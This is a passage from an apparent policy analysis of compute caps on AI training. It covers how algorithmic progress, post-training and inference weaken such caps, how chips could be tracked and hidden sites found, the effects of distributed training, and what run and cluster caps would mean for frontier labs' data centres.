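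Barnett also counts every innovation equally, while Gundlach and colleagues found that a few account for most of the gains. Counting them equally could make a cap look either more or less effective than it would be. The transformer contributed the most in their study and took little compute to invent, but most of its advantage appeared only when developers used far more compute. Under a low cap, someone might still have invented it in 2017, but its advantage would have stayed much smaller.

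Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, which seems right for caps of 10^24 FLOP and above. They might reduce g, but hardly to 1, so a fixed cap would still become looser. This is the main reason MIRI wants to restrict research directly. It also weakens a common hope for export controls on chips, since rivals who can't get enough chips for the largest models may still have enough to invent better algorithms.

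### Does training compute still track danger?

A falling cap rests on the assumption that a model's training compute and the methods of the time largely determine how dangerous it is. Caputo (2025) doubts this in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*. In January 2025, he cited reports that the latest large pre-training runs had disappointed the leading labs, while models that reason at length before answering kept improving. If so, laws based on the size of the pre-training run would miss the models of most concern.

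Events since then have partly supported him. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Epoch AI also found that on some tests reasoning models were as big an improvement as the transformer. But labs seem to be using these methods in addition to scaling up, since the largest runs have kept growing and Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-5.

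Lawmakers can deal with some of this by counting post-training towards the cap. Heim advised against counting it towards reporting thresholds, because companies fine-tune the same model repeatedly for different customers, and each version would need a new report. Under a ban, following that advice would mean a developer could pre-train a model up to 10^27 FLOP and then use ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning. The EU and California already count later training, so the rule is workable.

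Better post-training methods are harder to account for, because they can improve a model a lot with little compute. Many techniques improve a model as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some improve it more than a 20-fold increase would. A buffer can cover existing techniques, and a higher value of g can cover steady improvement. Epoch AI's tenfold estimate includes post-training, while the threefold one doesn't, so lawmakers who accept this objection should lower the cap faster.

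That doesn't work for inference. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains that a developer can make up for less training by letting a model think for longer, or by having it try a problem many times and keeping the best answer. A cap on training runs doesn't limit this, however low it is set. Of the main proposals, only Aguirre's limit on all the compute behind an output would cover it directly.

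Inference costs money each time someone uses the model, so it is an expensive substitute for training in a product with millions of users. But the cost may not deter someone who wants to do serious harm once. Scher cites a study in which language models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each. He concludes that whether a model can do the task matters more than how much inference it takes.

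A compute cap would also miss small specialised models. Researchers once used MegaSyn, a tool for designing medicines, to search for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic. It produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including known chemical weapons. A separate, much lower cap for biology and chemistry could cover some of these tools, but Heim notes that biological tools need about 100 times less compute than general models, so the cap would affect many laboratories.

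These gaps are serious if the aim is to prevent every catastrophe AI could help cause, but less so if the aim is to prevent superintelligence, since neither a small chemistry model nor a weak model with more time to think is likely to become superintelligent. Even for that purpose, a cap is less secure than it seemed in 2024, when Heim expected that post-training wouldn't let a model skip several generations of scaling, because labs now spend much more on post-training.

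### Would lifting the cap cause a jump?

Some critics of the 2023 letter worried that a pause would end in a sudden jump. The same worry applies to caps, because people might have to cope in a few months with changes that would otherwise have taken years.

How large the jump would be depends on the kind of cap. Suppose a cap lasts five years, computing becomes 1.3 times cheaper each year and algorithms improve threefold. Under a fixed cap, developers use the better algorithms as they appear, so mostly chips are left over. The same budget buys 1.3^5, or about 3.7 times, as much compute at the end. Under a cap that falls to hold effective compute constant, the algorithms are left over as well, and the jump in effective compute is

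1.3^5 × 3^5 ≈ 900

With tenfold progress, it would be about 370,000. A falling cap holds capabilities steadier but leads to a much larger jump if it ends suddenly.

The jump could be bigger still if companies kept buying chips to serve their customers, because they could switch those chips to training on the day the cap ended. It would also be hard to predict, because developers would have methods that nobody had tried at full scale, and some might work far better there than in small experiments.

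Even so, developers wouldn't necessarily end up ahead of where they would have been without a cap. If training runs grow 4.5-fold a year and algorithms improve threefold, effective compute rises about 450,000-fold in five years, far more than a 900-fold jump after five years of no growth. The main harm is that the jump skips the steps in between, when people could have seen problems develop and responded to them.

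Governments could restore those steps by raising the cap gradually. Three tenfold increases in effective compute would cover a 900-fold jump, and regulators could test the new models after each increase. A cap on research, like the one in MIRI's draft, would also leave fewer unused ideas. Barnett suggests that researchers short of compute would turn to methods that suit small models. If so, fewer of the new ideas would be ready for use in very large ones.

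But a gradual exit requires someone to stay in control of it. If a treaty collapsed because one country broke it, that country's rivals would probably train the largest models they could as quickly as possible. The objection is therefore strongest against a falling cap with fragile political support, such as one that the next Congress could repeal.

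## Whether a cap could be enforced

An inspector checking whether a developer has broken a cap needs to know which computations count and where the chips are. Lawmakers can define which computations count through careful drafting. Locating the chips is harder, and gets harder as the cap gets lower.

### Which computation belongs to a run

Developers usually train a model over several sessions, building on earlier models, using text that other models wrote and adding more training later. If a law counted only the compute used in the final session, a developer could stay under almost any cap by splitting up the training or reusing earlier models.

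The researcher David Dalrymple proposed one of the strictest counting rules in 2023, in a post that the AI Alignment Forum's *Compute Governance* page lists as *Compute Thresholds*. He would count every computation in a model's causal history back to September 2021. This includes the base model, any models that generated training data, and everything that went into those models in turn:

total for a model = its own training + the totals of all models it builds on or learns from

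Suppose a company spends 10^22 FLOP adapting a model that took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. The adapted model's total is still about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so under a cap of 10^24 nobody could adapt it. MIRI's draft agreement avoids this by setting a separate limit for post-training old models.

Aguirre's rule is similar, but stops counting wherever a human has significantly changed the input. A fixed date leaves less room for argument, but is hard to apply to newer data because the web now contains much AI-written text, and nobody can trace all of it to the models that produced it. Dalrymple would require no further tracing from developers who start from random numbers and use only data that provably existed before September 2021. By December 2026, that would mean doing without more than five years of text and code. Most developers would presumably prefer to estimate how much of their data came from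 AI, and the regulator would have to decide which estimates to accept.

Dalrymple also weights operations by their numerical precision. A multiplication of 8-bit numbers counts as one standard FLOP, a 4-bit one as 0.7, a 16-bit one as 1.2 and a 32-bit one as 1.3. An H100 performs twice as many 8-bit as 16-bit operations per second, so a developer who switches from 16 to 8 bits would use up the allowance about 1.7 times as fast. Under MIRI's rule, which counts 8-bit and 16-bit operations equally, the developer would use it up twice as fast. To measure the size of a cluster, however, Scher and colleagues multiply operations per second by the number of bits, so an H100 counts the same at either precision. The right weight depends on how much each kind of operation contributes to the finished model. Dalrymple suggests basing the weights on training runs that differ only in number format.

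A counting rule also needs a definition of training. Scher and colleagues include any process that adjusts a model's parameters by learning or search, so reinforcement learning counts as well as pre-training. They would also presume that anyone who develops AI without permission and above the limits is trying to build superintelligence, so a prosecutor would not have to prove intent.

Enforcing a cap requires checking how much compute developers use. Ansari points out that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers' own figures, and that none of them has an independent technical way to verify these. That may be good enough for a reporting duty, but a developer has a much stronger reason to underreport under a cap.

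### Keeping monitored chips within the rules

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding hidden ones. They expect the first two to remain manageable as the compute needed for a violation shrinks, but not the third.

For the first task, they assume that all large groups of chips are in declared facilities. Inspectors would work on site with tamper-proof cameras and measure the power and network traffic outside the chips. Ansari cites software that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, across ten kinds of model, from signs such as power use and memory traffic. But at that rate, a data centre with 1,000 jobs a day would produce about 50 wrong labels a day, and nobody has systematically tested the software against a developer trying to fool it.

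Inspectors could also rerun parts of a declared training run. In a design by Yonadav Shavit, each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model's parameters and computes a short fingerprint of it. The developer later hands over a record of the whole run. Inspectors repeat the training between two snapshots and check whether they get the same result. They also pick chips at random and check whether their fingerprints match a declared run.

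If a share f of the chips took part in undeclared training and inspectors check n chips, their chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^n

In a data centre with 100,000 chips, a secret run on 1,000 of them would use 1% of the chips. Checking 300 chips at random would expose it with a probability of about 95%. The run would need 29 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, so a check every week or two would leave time to stop it. This calculation assumes that the chips' own records are accurate, and ensuring that is the difficult part. Shavit says a secure and efficient version of the protocol still needs work.

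As a last resort, the operator can cut the power, and inspectors can verify that the chips stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this fallback reliable, and it is the main reason they think the first task is solvable. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that the chips could then no longer run existing models either. Governments would find it much easier to agree to a cap if chatbots stayed online, so better monitoring matters even with a reliable off-switch. Barnett thinks current monitoring methods must advance beyond prototypes and be able to withstand attacks by governments.

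### Tracking new chips

Only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that joins this memory to the processor. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore think that governments could track each new chip from the factory to a monitored facility and, in the worst case, halt production. Barnett agrees that tracking new chips is much easier than finding those already sold, and recommends steering small customers towards renting chips in the cloud.

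MIRI's draft shows what complete tracking would involve. Each country would submit a register of its large clusters, with serial numbers where available, and update it every 90 days. Owners would give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips and would need approval for the move. A broken chip would count as a working one until officials had certified its destruction.

The United States is considering a much smaller step. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require a way to verify the location of exported AI chips, mainly to stop smuggling to China. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia privately told him it could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking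 Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this. Lawmakers are negotiating the act as part of the annual defence bill.

One possible way to check a chip's location is for a trusted server to send it a coded question that only that chip can answer, and measure how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so if the trip there and back takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. This is often enough to show which part of the world a chip is in, but not which building. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide system would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. H100s already contain secure hardware that could support this method.

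The act might not produce such a system, though. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March, which would let the Commerce Department choose periodic audits instead. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that inspections need to be random or at very short notice, as they are for nuclear sites. The committee's version also covers only chips that go to or move within foreign countries. Most of the world's AI chips are in American data centres, so the act would do little to enforce a cap in the United States.

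Even a very good register could miss enough chips to matter. A register that covered 99.9% of the world's roughly 20.2 million frontier AI chips would miss about 20,000. If a single group got hold of all of these, and each counted as one H100-equivalent, the group could reach 10^24 FLOP in a day and a half or 10^25 in two weeks, but would need four years for 10^27.

### Finding hidden sites

Governments would have to search for chips outside the register. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw about 10 megawatts, are mostly detectable if nobody is trying to hide them. Smaller sites are much harder to detect.

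The main clue to an AI cluster in satellite images is its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs large water-cooled chillers or a row of cooling towers, which are rare on such a small building. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above roughly 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets, and one with 100 fits entirely inside a 12-metre container.

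Electricity records become less useful in the same way. Researchers estimated in 2023 that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide were above 10 megawatts. Inspectors could plausibly look at each one, though they would have to rule out cryptocurrency mines, smelters and other heavy users. There were 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts, and millions of ordinary businesses use about that much power.

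Investigators can also start from sales records and company documents. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the company that owns them. It attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China as a whole and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace many of these too, leaving perhaps a million chips unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. That limit is weak, because a million chips working together could reach 10^27 FLOP in 29 days. Knowing who owns the chips also doesn't reveal where they are. Epoch AI had located only 15% of them, although itSearched only public sources and looked only for large facilities.

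Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study, in which software examined satellite images. The software found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones, of which the sample had only four. Intelligence agencies may do better with secret methods, but deliberate concealment makes detection harder at any size. Koopmanschap and Barten say that hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out, although concealing one at the top of that range would be difficult.

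They also assume substantial political cooperation. They leave out legal and commercial obstacles, and don't discuss how the United States and China would check each other or what would happen after a violation was found. Barnett expects military data centres to be a particular problem, since a government may refuse to admit a rival's inspectors even if it has nothing to hide. As a precedent, he cites the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. Nuclear inspectors had an easier search, though, because missile silos are harder to mistake for ordinary buildings than data centres are.

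### What the detection limit means for each cap

The times in this table assume 40% utilisation.

| H100-equivalents | Power | How easy the site is to find | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Looks like ordinary equipment | 9.5 months | 7.9 years | 790 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Hard to tell from a hospital or hotel | 29 days | 9.5 months | 79 years |
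| 10,000 | 10 MW | Mostly detectable | 2.9 days | 29 days | 7.9 years |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Difficult to hide | 7 hours | 2.9 days | 9.5 months |

A site at the edge of detectability could break MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP in about three days, and the 10^25 limit in Sanders and Casar's bill in about a month. It would take almost eight years to break the cap of 10^27 in Aguirre's plan. The smallest site that could break a cap of C FLOP within a year has

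N = C / (0.4 × 10^15 × 3.15 × 10^7)

Reaching a cap of 10^24 FLOP in a year would take about 80 H100-equivalents. A cap of 10^25 would take about 800, and a cap of 10^27 about 80,000.

Governments could therefore enforce a cap of 10^27 largely by watching big buildings. That wouldn't work for a cap of 10^24 or 10^25, because a site could break the cap and still be too small to notice. Enforcing a low cap requires knowing where the chips are, which is why MIRI's draft adds a limit of 16 chips outside monitored sites. Inspectors would have to use sales records and informants to find anyone who ignored that limit, since they couldn't spot such small sites from the air.

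A high cap loses this advantage if it is lowered to keep pace with better algorithms. A cap that started at 10^27 FLOP and fell threefold a year would reach 1.3 × 10^26 in less than two years, and a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could exceed that level within a year. If the cap fell tenfold a year, it would reach that level in about 11 months. More efficient chips further shorten the time before such a site could exceed the cap. If a chip does twice as much work per watt, a 10-megawatt site reaches any given limit in half the time.

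Inspectors also need to catch a forbidden run before it finishes. Barnett argues that once a dangerous model exists, its developer can't prove to other countries that every copy is gone. The weights of the best openly available models take up only about one terabyte, and ordinary training produces many copies on different chips. If someone discovers a site of 10,000 chips after a year, the site is probably still years from breaking a high cap, but under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, a forbidden model might already have existed for most of that year.

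A register would gradually make the search easier. If every new chip went to a monitored site, the hidden stock could not grow and would shrink as chips wore out. Koopmanschap and Barten note that governments would then need to find hidden capacity only once, when the agreement began. This is a strong reason to start the register long before anyone agrees on a cap, since each year of untracked sales adds to the stock that inspectors would later have to find.

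### Limits built into the chips

Manufacturers could build a cluster cap into the hardware. Aguirre and others would limit the connections between chips rather than the speed of each chip, because a company could make up for slower chips by connecting more of them.

Under a proposal called the "Fixed Set", each chip would communicate at full speed only with a preauthorised group of other chips. Its connections to all other chips would be slow, for example less than one gigabyte per second. The size of the group would cap the cluster, and no one would have to monitor what the chips were computing. Ansari rates such limits as speculative, the lowest of four grades of readiness, when they are built into the chips, but thinks that limits on the surrounding network equipment are possible in the near term.

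Speed limits and off-switches are one grade higher. Ansari considers them technically plausible, but no working prototypes exist yet. One design would spread about 10,000 security circuits across each chip, and every circuit would disable part of the chip if the chip's licence ran out. At up to 40,000 transistors each, the circuits would take up about half a percent of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Ansari suspects this estimate is too low, because circuits that resist physical attacks need to be larger.

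A cheaper option is to adapt the counters that H100s already use to record their operations. Nvidia built them to help programmers find errors, and a chip's owner can get at them through the chip's software, so they would be useful mainly with cooperative companies. Ansari thinks a treaty between rivals wouldn't require tamper-proof chips, as long as tampering left traces that an inspector could find. A government with a good laboratory might alter a few chips, but altering thousands one by one would be impractical. Ansari worries more about a government planting a flaw in the design or at the factory, because that would affect every chip.

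Ansari cites an estimate that these on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough of the world's chips. If the work started now, it would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. By then, a cap that started at 10^27 FLOP and fell threefold a year would be between 2.4 × 10^24 and 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. On-chip limits could therefore help enforce a low cap, but a government that wanted a cap this decade would have to rely on inspectors and registers.

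Licensing also raises a political objection, because whoever issues the licences could switch off another country's computers. Today the issuer would probably be the United States or a few other chip-producing countries. One suggestion is to require several governments to consent to each licence. This protects countries from each other, but it might also let one of them hold up everyone's licences in a dispute.

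### Training across distant sites

A cluster cap depends on it being hard for a company to train one model on several clusters at once. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes two ways to do this. A large company can link its own data centres, or a community can pool computers over the internet.

Training across multiple sites is already happening on a modest scale. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and Nvidia has tested training between two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* Each site keeps a copy of the model and trains it on a share of the data. The sites then combine their proposed changes to the parameters so the copies stay identical.

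Epoch AI estimated what it would take to split a training run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP across 23 sites in the eastern United States, with a total power of 10 gigawatts. The sites would have to synchronise after every batch of data, about every five seconds. Signals would take 24 milliseconds to travel through the 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre, and sending the data would take about another 200 milliseconds. In the worst case, synchronising would add five days to a 100-day run. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single large sites where they can get the power, because these are simpler to build and run.

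A cluster cap applied to each site separately would therefore hardly slow a rich company. A cap of 10^20 FLOP/s would make the company split its chips among more sites and pay for more cables. The law would have to treat linked sites as one cluster, as MIRI's draft does when chips work on a task together. Regulators could probably enforce this against a company that operates openly, because private cables on that scale require construction permits and generate invoices. But they would have to count chips across linked sites instead of in one building, so a cluster cap would lose some of the simplicity that makes it attractive. A run cap needs no change, since it counts a model's total compute wherever the chips are.

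The largest training runs conducted over the internet by the end of 2025 had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute of the largest ordinary runs, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). Their compute had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for frontier models. At that rate they would pass 10^25 FLOP around the end of 2026 and 10^27 in mid-2028. Epoch AI thinks the technical problems are solvable but doubts that these projects will gather enough chips to catch up with the frontier this decade. For comparison, the largest volunteer computing project so far, which simulated proteins, could at its peak have performed about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days.

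Volunteers probably won't be able to exceed a cap of 10^27 for some years, but they may be able to exceed one of 10^24. Projects that recruit strangers over the internet are easy to find, and a government could order the organisers to stop. A secret project would be harder to catch. Rahman (2026) concludes in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that limits on cluster size alone leave a gap in enforcement, which governments can narrow by tracking chips and memory, rewarding whistleblowers and carrying out inspections.

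Barnett lists other possible responses, each with a drawback. Governments could lower the number of chips people may keep without monitoring, but they would have to monitor many more owners. They could ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, but a skilled group might disguise it. Barnett would also restrict research into distributed training. That research has ordinary uses, such as coping with broken chips and using older ones, and companies including Google continue to publish it.

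Spreading a run over many small sites also wastes compute, which helps enforcers. In published experiments, going from one site to eight had about the same effect as cutting training compute by a third. If that pattern held for 10,000 sites, the developer would need about six times as much compute to get an equally good model. The wasted operations count toward a run cap too, so a model trained this way would still be much weaker at the limit than one trained in a single data centre. Anyone trying to make up the difference in secret would need more chips, and a register would be more likely to reveal that they were missing.

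## What caps would mean for the frontier labs

The frontier labs have already exceeded most of the proposed caps. A cap of 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP would bar them from repeating training runs they finished years ago, and the largest data centre of 2026 could reach 10^27 FLOP in less than a month. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both said in 2026 that AI needs limits, but they want to limit how fast or how far capabilities advance rather than limit compute.

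### The largest training runs

The largest training run with a public estimate was for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and still listed it as the record in July 2026. The labs have released stronger models since Grok 4 but rarely disclose their training compute, so the true record is probably higher.

Past growth gives a rough idea of how much higher. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. If that continued after Grok 4, the largest run in December 2026, about 1.4 years later, would have used

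5 × 10^26 × 5^1.4 ≈ 5 × 10^27 FLOP

This estimate may be too high. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, so training compute doesn't always rise with each new model. The chip supply has also grown more slowly than training runs. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, as Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. If the largest run had grown at that rate, it would now use about 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP.

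Training runs can grow faster than the chip supply for a while, because frontier labs use only a minority of the world's AI compute and can take a larger share. Epoch AI expects that the top labs may take much more of it within a few years. After that, their compute could grow only about as fast as chip production, unless the industry's annual spending, already approaching roughly $1 trillion, rose far above that level.

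### The largest sites

All of the leading American labs use sites that draw hundreds of megawatts. The table gives the power of the computing equipment, without cooling.

| Site | Main AI users | Size in 2026 | Planned size |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Anthropic | 1,037 MW | Not given |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 946 MW, 1.11 million H100-equivalents | 1,531 MW, 1.82 million H100-equivalents in early 2027 |
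| Stargate Abilene, Texas | OpenAI | 824 MW | Not given |
| Columbus area, Ohio | Google | About 500 MW for AI | Not given |
| New Albany, Ohio | Meta | Slightly below Google's 500 MW | Not given |
| Stargate New Mexico | OpenAI | Under construction | 5.1 million H100-equivalents in late 2028 |

The power figures for the three largest sites come from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The chip counts for Colossus 2, which belongs to xAI's successor SpaceXAI, come from Epoch AI's page on the site (2026), and those for New Mexico from *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* (2026). The figures for Google and Meta are estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reported in Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026*. Google spreads its Columbus capacity over several campuses.

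Epoch AI's figures for the largest site differ. A page from early November 2026 gives 1.5 million H100-equivalents. A week later, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) named Colossus 2 as the largest, with about 14 times the computing capacity of a Chinese site with 81,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 1.1 million. The calculations below use 1.1 million. With 1.5 million, the largest site would need about a quarter less time for each run.

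The conversion to FLOP/s also depends on the precision of the arithmetic. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* compares chips by their speed with 8-bit numbers, which is about 2 × 10^15 operations per second for an H100. The calculations below use the 16-bit speed, so a lab that trains with 8-bit numbers could finish in about half the time.

According to Epoch AI, the record for the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. SpaceX plans to expand much faster. *Elon Is Doing It Again* (Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2026) reports that the company wants about 13 gigawatts of capacity in 2027 and has 3.6 gigawatts under construction. They consider the plan possible, though it would roughly equal everything Google built between 1999 and 2026. At Colossus 2's ratio of about 1,200 H100-equivalents per megawatt, 13 gigawatts would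 power more than 15 million H100-equivalents across many sites.

### What each run cap would forbid

At 40% utilisation, Colossus 2 performs

1.11 × 10^6 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 4.4 × 10^20 FLOP/s

Dividing a run cap by this speed gives the time the site would need to reach it.

| Run cap | Existing models above it | Time on Colossus 2 | When the largest run passed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3 70B, GPT-4, Grok 4 | 37 minutes | Around 2021 |
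| 10^25 FLOP | GPT-4, Inflection-2, Gemini Ultra, Grok 4 | 6 hours | Before GPT-4's release in March 2023 |
| 10^27 FLOP | None with a public estimate | 26 days | Probably between late 2025 and spring 2026 |

The date for 10^24 FLOP is based on assumed fivefold yearly growth up to GPT-4's roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The dates for 10^27 FLOP are based on assumed growth in record training compute of between 2.5-fold and fivefold a year after Grok 4.

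A cap of 10^24 FLOP would rule out almost every well-known model of the last few years, including many that anyone can download. It wouldn't take developers back to the weak models of 2021, because methods have improved. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B has about 3 billion active parameters and was trained on about 36 trillion tokens, which works out to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. That run would have been legal, and the model outscored one that took about ten times as much compute. But Alibaba used larger models to help train it, and those would also have had to stay under the cap.

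A cap of 10^25 FLOP would forbid the original GPT-4 but still allow models such as Llama-3 70B and Yi Lightning, which Epoch AI places just below that level. The frontier labs couldn't train anything like their planned next generation, since even Grok 4 took 50 times as much compute as the cap allows.

Better algorithms would eventually make up the difference. The number of years before a run at a cap of C FLOP could match Grok 4 is

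ln(5 × 10^26 / C) / ln(g)

where g is the yearly gain from algorithmic progress. Counting from July 2025, a developer limited to 10^25 FLOP would catch up in early 2029 if g is 3, or in the spring of 2027 if g is 10. With 10^24 FLOP, it would take until early 2031 or the spring of 2028. A cap would therefore set the labs back by years, but perhaps not many, unless it fell over time or governments also restricted research.

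The effect of a cap at 10^27 FLOP is less certain. It would allow a training run with twice the compute of Grok 4's. Under the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, that doubling would remove about 10% of the prediction error that training can eliminate. A tenfold increase, which would come by December 2026 if the fivefold trend continues, would remove about 30%. The labs would have to get the rest of their improvement from better methods.

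If the record has followed either growth rate, the labs have already trained models above 10^27 FLOP without saying so. A cap at that level would then force them to scale down the next generation. A 90-day run on about 320,000 H100-equivalents would reach the cap, and Colossus 2 has more than three times as many. Raising the cap to 10^28 FLOP wouldn't help the labs for long, because at fivefold growth the record would reach it around May 2027.

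### What each cluster cap would forbid

The largest run that a cluster cap allows depends on how long a developer will wait. Epoch AI's study of the longest training runs suggests that runs of more than about nine months don't pay. In nine months, or about 2.4 × 10^7 seconds, a cluster at each cap could perform

- 10^20 × 0.4 × 2.4 × 10^7 ≈ 9.5 × 10^26 FLOP
- 10^19 × 0.4 × 2.4 × 10^7 ≈ 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP

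A cluster cap of 10^20 FLOP/s therefore works almost exactly like a run cap of 10^27 FLOP. A developer could repeat Grok 4's training run in about five months and train a model nearly twice as large, but could hardly go further. Under the stricter cap of 10^19 FLOP/s, training GPT-4 would take about two months and training Grok 4 would take four years.

The labs have far outgrown both caps. SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 reached 100,000 H100-equivalents, or 10^20 FLOP/s, in September 2024, before Aguirre published his limit. To comply, the owner of Colossus 2 would have to divide it into 12 separate clusters under the higher cap or 112 under the lower one. Stargate New Mexico would have to be divided into 52 or 511.

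Some sites might need less rebuilding than this suggests. Epoch AI counts buildings as one data centre if they share an owner or operator and are within roughly ten kilometres of each other, even if no network connects them. Some of the largest sites may therefore already consist of several clusters, though under a rule like the one in MIRI's draft, these would count as one if they were used together to train a model.

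Setting these limits in FLOP/s rather than in chips also matters. Cottier and Bye put Nvidia's B200 and B300 at about 2.5 H100-equivalents each. Under a cap of 100,000 chips, a developer with B200s or B300s could therefore train about 2.5 times as fast as one with H100s, and each new generation of chips would loosen the cap further.

### What the labs could still do

Most of the proposals would let the labs keep selling their existing models. The main exceptions are Miotti and Wasil's treaty, which bans possession of any model above its cap, and the list of forbidden capabilities in Sanders and Casar's bill. The labs could also serve customers from clusters that comply with a cluster cap.

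The labs could also train many smaller models. At 40% utilisation, Colossus 2 can perform about 1.4 × 10^28 FLOP in a year, enough for 14 runs at a cap of 10^27 FLOP, 1,400 at 10^25 or 14,000 at 10^24. By the end of 2027, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should be able to do more than 225 GPT-4-scale runs every month (Lee, 2025, *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*). A company could offer separate models for law, chemistry and programming, and send each question to the right one.

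Many of those runs would probably be experiments, because a lab that can't use its chips to train a larger model has a strong reason to use them to find better methods. Even if each project took 10^24 FLOP, the amount Barnett projects for a typical innovation in 2028, a frontier lab could carry out thousands of projects a year and stay under the lowest run cap by splitting each one into several runs. It could also use its existing models to design the experiments and write the code.

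A cap on training runs might therefore speed up algorithmic progress at first, even though the labs couldn't test new methods at the largest scale.

### The money already spent

Epoch AI puts the capital cost of Colossus 2 at $35.8 billion, rising to $58 billion with the expansion planned for early 2027. One training run at a cap of 10^27 FLOP would occupy the present site for 26 days, or 7% of a year. A run at 10^25 FLOP would take less than 0.1% of a year. The owner would have to find other uses for nearly all of the site's computing capacity.

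Under a run cap, much of the hardware could be put to other uses. Anthropic and the coding company Cursor already use Colossus 2 alongside its owner, so the site can earn money as a cloud provider. Labs also need chips to answer their customers' requests. Most of the world's AI compute goes to companies other than the frontier labs, and a run cap wouldn't directly affect those companies unless they also train very large models.

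The loss would fall mainly on people who invested expecting models to keep improving rapidly. Anthropic raised $81 billion in November 2026 in the largest initial public offering on record (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Before the offering, it was preparing to present investors with a potential market of $30 trillion. If a cap kept models from becoming good enough to do most office work, much of that market would arrive later or not at all. But better algorithms would still improve models under a cap, so a cap of 10^27 FLOP would probably cost investors much less than one of 10^24.

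A cluster cap would waste more hardware than a run cap. The fast network that lets a million chips train one model is of little use to a company that must divide them into groups of 10,000. Sites still under construction would be easier to adapt. Epoch AI estimates that building a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years, so a cap announced two years in advance would give owners time to redesign most of these sites.

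### How rivals would catch up

A run cap would take away much of the advantage of having the most chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is probably one of the largest in China. Cottier and Bye estimate that it has about 81,000 H100-equivalents (90% confidence interval: 36,000 to 141,000), or 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. They expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028.

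At the central estimate, Horinger could reach 10^27 FLOP in about a year and 10^25 in less than four days. Under a worldwide cap of 10^25, a developer there could train the largest legal model almost as easily as an American lab. A cluster cap of 10^20 FLOP/s would favour Huawei even more, because Horinger is already below it while the American sites would have to be split up.

American labs would keep some advantages under a shared cap. They could run more experiments and serve more customers, and they might have better algorithms and data. Smaller American companies would gain too. Under a cap of 10^25 FLOP, the largest run would cost about $12.5 million in chip time, which dozens of start-ups could afford. Under a cap of 10^27 FLOP, it would cost about $1.25 billion.

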